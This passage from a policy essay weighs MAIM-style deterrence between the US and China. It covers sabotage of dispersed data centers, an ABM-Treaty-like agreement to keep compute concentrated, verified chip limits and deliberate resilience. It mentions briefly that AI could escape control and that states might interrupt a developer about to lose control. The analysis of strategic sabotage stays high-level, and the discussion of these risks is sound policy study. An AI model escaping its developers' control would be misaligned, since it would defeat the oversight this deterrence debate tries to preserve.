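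Hendrycks and Khoja believe that powerful states could block the supply of chips for months or years, but this would have little effect on a state that already had the chips it needed. A high-altitude nuclear explosion could damage installed chips wherever they were, and Delaney thinks a few such explosions could set AI development back by years. But a state that was unwilling to bomb 20 buildings would be unlikely to choose a nuclear attack as a safer option.

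Iran's threats spread to a whole industry in 2026. After the drone strikes on Amazon, its Revolutionary Guards published a list of dozens of facilities belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies, according to Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*. This is evidence that a state can make such threats, but not that dispersal causes them, because Iran was retaliating for a war and its targets had not become hard to hit.

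Game theory suggests why sabotage would probably continue in some form even if training were dispersed. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Suppose an attacker loses 1 unit by carrying out sabotage and gains 3 by holding its rival back, so sabotage leaves it better off. If dispersal reduces the gain from missile strikes to half a unit, they would leave the attacker worse off, but hacking that loses it 0.1 units and gains it 1 would still leave it better off.

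### Agreeing to keep compute concentrated

The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's post proposes that states which value mutual vulnerability could agree to centralize their compute even when technology no longer requires it. They would also disclose how much compute they had and not harden it against attack.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a precedent for choosing to stay vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to limit its missile defenses to two sites, later one, with up to 100 interceptors per site. Their cities remained exposed, so neither side had to fear that the other could attack and then block the retaliation. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

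Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. But MAIM is more like Cold War deterrence than he allows. Under the ABM Treaty, cities were vulnerable but many of the weapons aimed at them were not. Data centers would similarly be vulnerable under an agreement on compute, but a state that lost its own could still use its missiles and hackers against its rival's.

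A more serious difference is that destroying an enemy's data centers, unlike destroying its cities, puts the attacker ahead in a race, at least until the enemy retaliates. A state that thought it could protect its own data centers for a few months would be tempted to strike first.

An agreement could still make a crisis less deadly. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should support building data centers far from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. Delaney also suggests that they oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see the work being done and would have less need for missiles. But weak security helps everyone who wants to attack or steal a model, including terrorists and states outside the agreement.

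Compliance would also be harder to check than it was for missile defenses, which needed enormous radars that took years to build. American satellites spotted an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, before it was finished, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. A company can truck chips into an existing data center much faster than a government can build such a radar. Companies short of electricity would also have a legitimate reason to ask for exceptions, and every exception would leave a network that a government could use for a secret project.

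### Verified limits on chips

Governments could instead limit the number of advanced chips, wherever they are. This would work better against dispersed training, because an inspector who can count a state's chips doesn't have to know which sites are working together. As with export controls, slow links between sites would make the limit stricter. Hendrycks and Khoja favor both location verification for chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. Delaney recommends funding research on verification whether or not one supports MAIM.

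But the inspectors would have to find nearly all the chips. Suppose the United States has about 26 million H100-equivalents, three quarters of the estimated world total in late 2026. If inspectors accounted for 95 percent, about 1.3 million would still be missing, slightly more than the number in the one-gigawatt campus in the earlier example. If China had 14 percent of the world total, 5 percent of its chips would be about 245,000. In 100 days, those chips could perform roughly 2.5 times as many operations as it took to train Grok 4, or about 1.4 times as many if slow links reduced their output by a factor of 1.8.

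The same standard of inspection would therefore leave the United States with over five times as much hidden compute as China, and China might reasonably demand a stricter one. The limit would also have to fall over time, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips.

Politics may be a greater obstacle than counting. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) sees a modest foundation for cooperation in the two countries' November 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But that agreement required neither side to give up equipment or admit inspectors. Some contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) think traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI. Root, however, finds that shared dangers, such as AI that escapes control or spreads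 to terrorists, could create conditions for cooperation.

### Deliberate resilience

Some of the RAND critics want the United States to make its AI industry hard to disable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose combining resilience with new defenses against AI-enabled weapons, so that the country could get through the transition to AGI however it unfolds. They don't aim to win the AI race or slow it down. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller says that treating AI as a winner-takes-all race draws attention away from keeping the competition stable.

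Mazarr's version begins with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Because neither would fully trust the other, he also proposes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, and adding spare capacity and active defenses. A rival has less reason to attack a project it can't destroy. The United States could do much of this without China's consent, and these measures would also protect against a state like Iran, which a US-China agreement wouldn't restrain.

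Spare capacity costs far more than defenses. The American Security Project calls for at least $500 billion of additional investment in AI compute by 2030, and $2 billion for cyber and physical defenses. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, $500 billion would buy about 13 gigawatts. As long as demand for chips exceeds supply, companies will also want to use the spare chips, which would then be unavailable in an emergency.

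*Rideout* presents its strategy as relatively low-cost, according to No News Is Not Good News' *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post. The post disputes this and also argues that Beijing could mistake hardening for preparation for a breakout. This second argument is sound, and Hendrycks and Khoja make essentially the same one when they say they expect an opaque, heavily hardened race to cause panic. Dispersal that companies have carried out openly to get electricity might be less alarming than a sudden government program to move chips underground.

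The disagreement depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects a long series of uneven advances, none of which would give one country complete dominance. If he is right, rivals have little reason to attack, and resilience mostly guards against mistakes. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated AI research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months or years. In that case, protecting one country's data centers would not help the country that was behind, and its leaders might threaten cities or power grids because they could no longer threaten the project.

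Resilience also weakens a safeguard that MAIM's supporters want. If a developer were about to lose control of its AI, other states could no longer easily interrupt the project and would have to rely on the developer's government to stop it.
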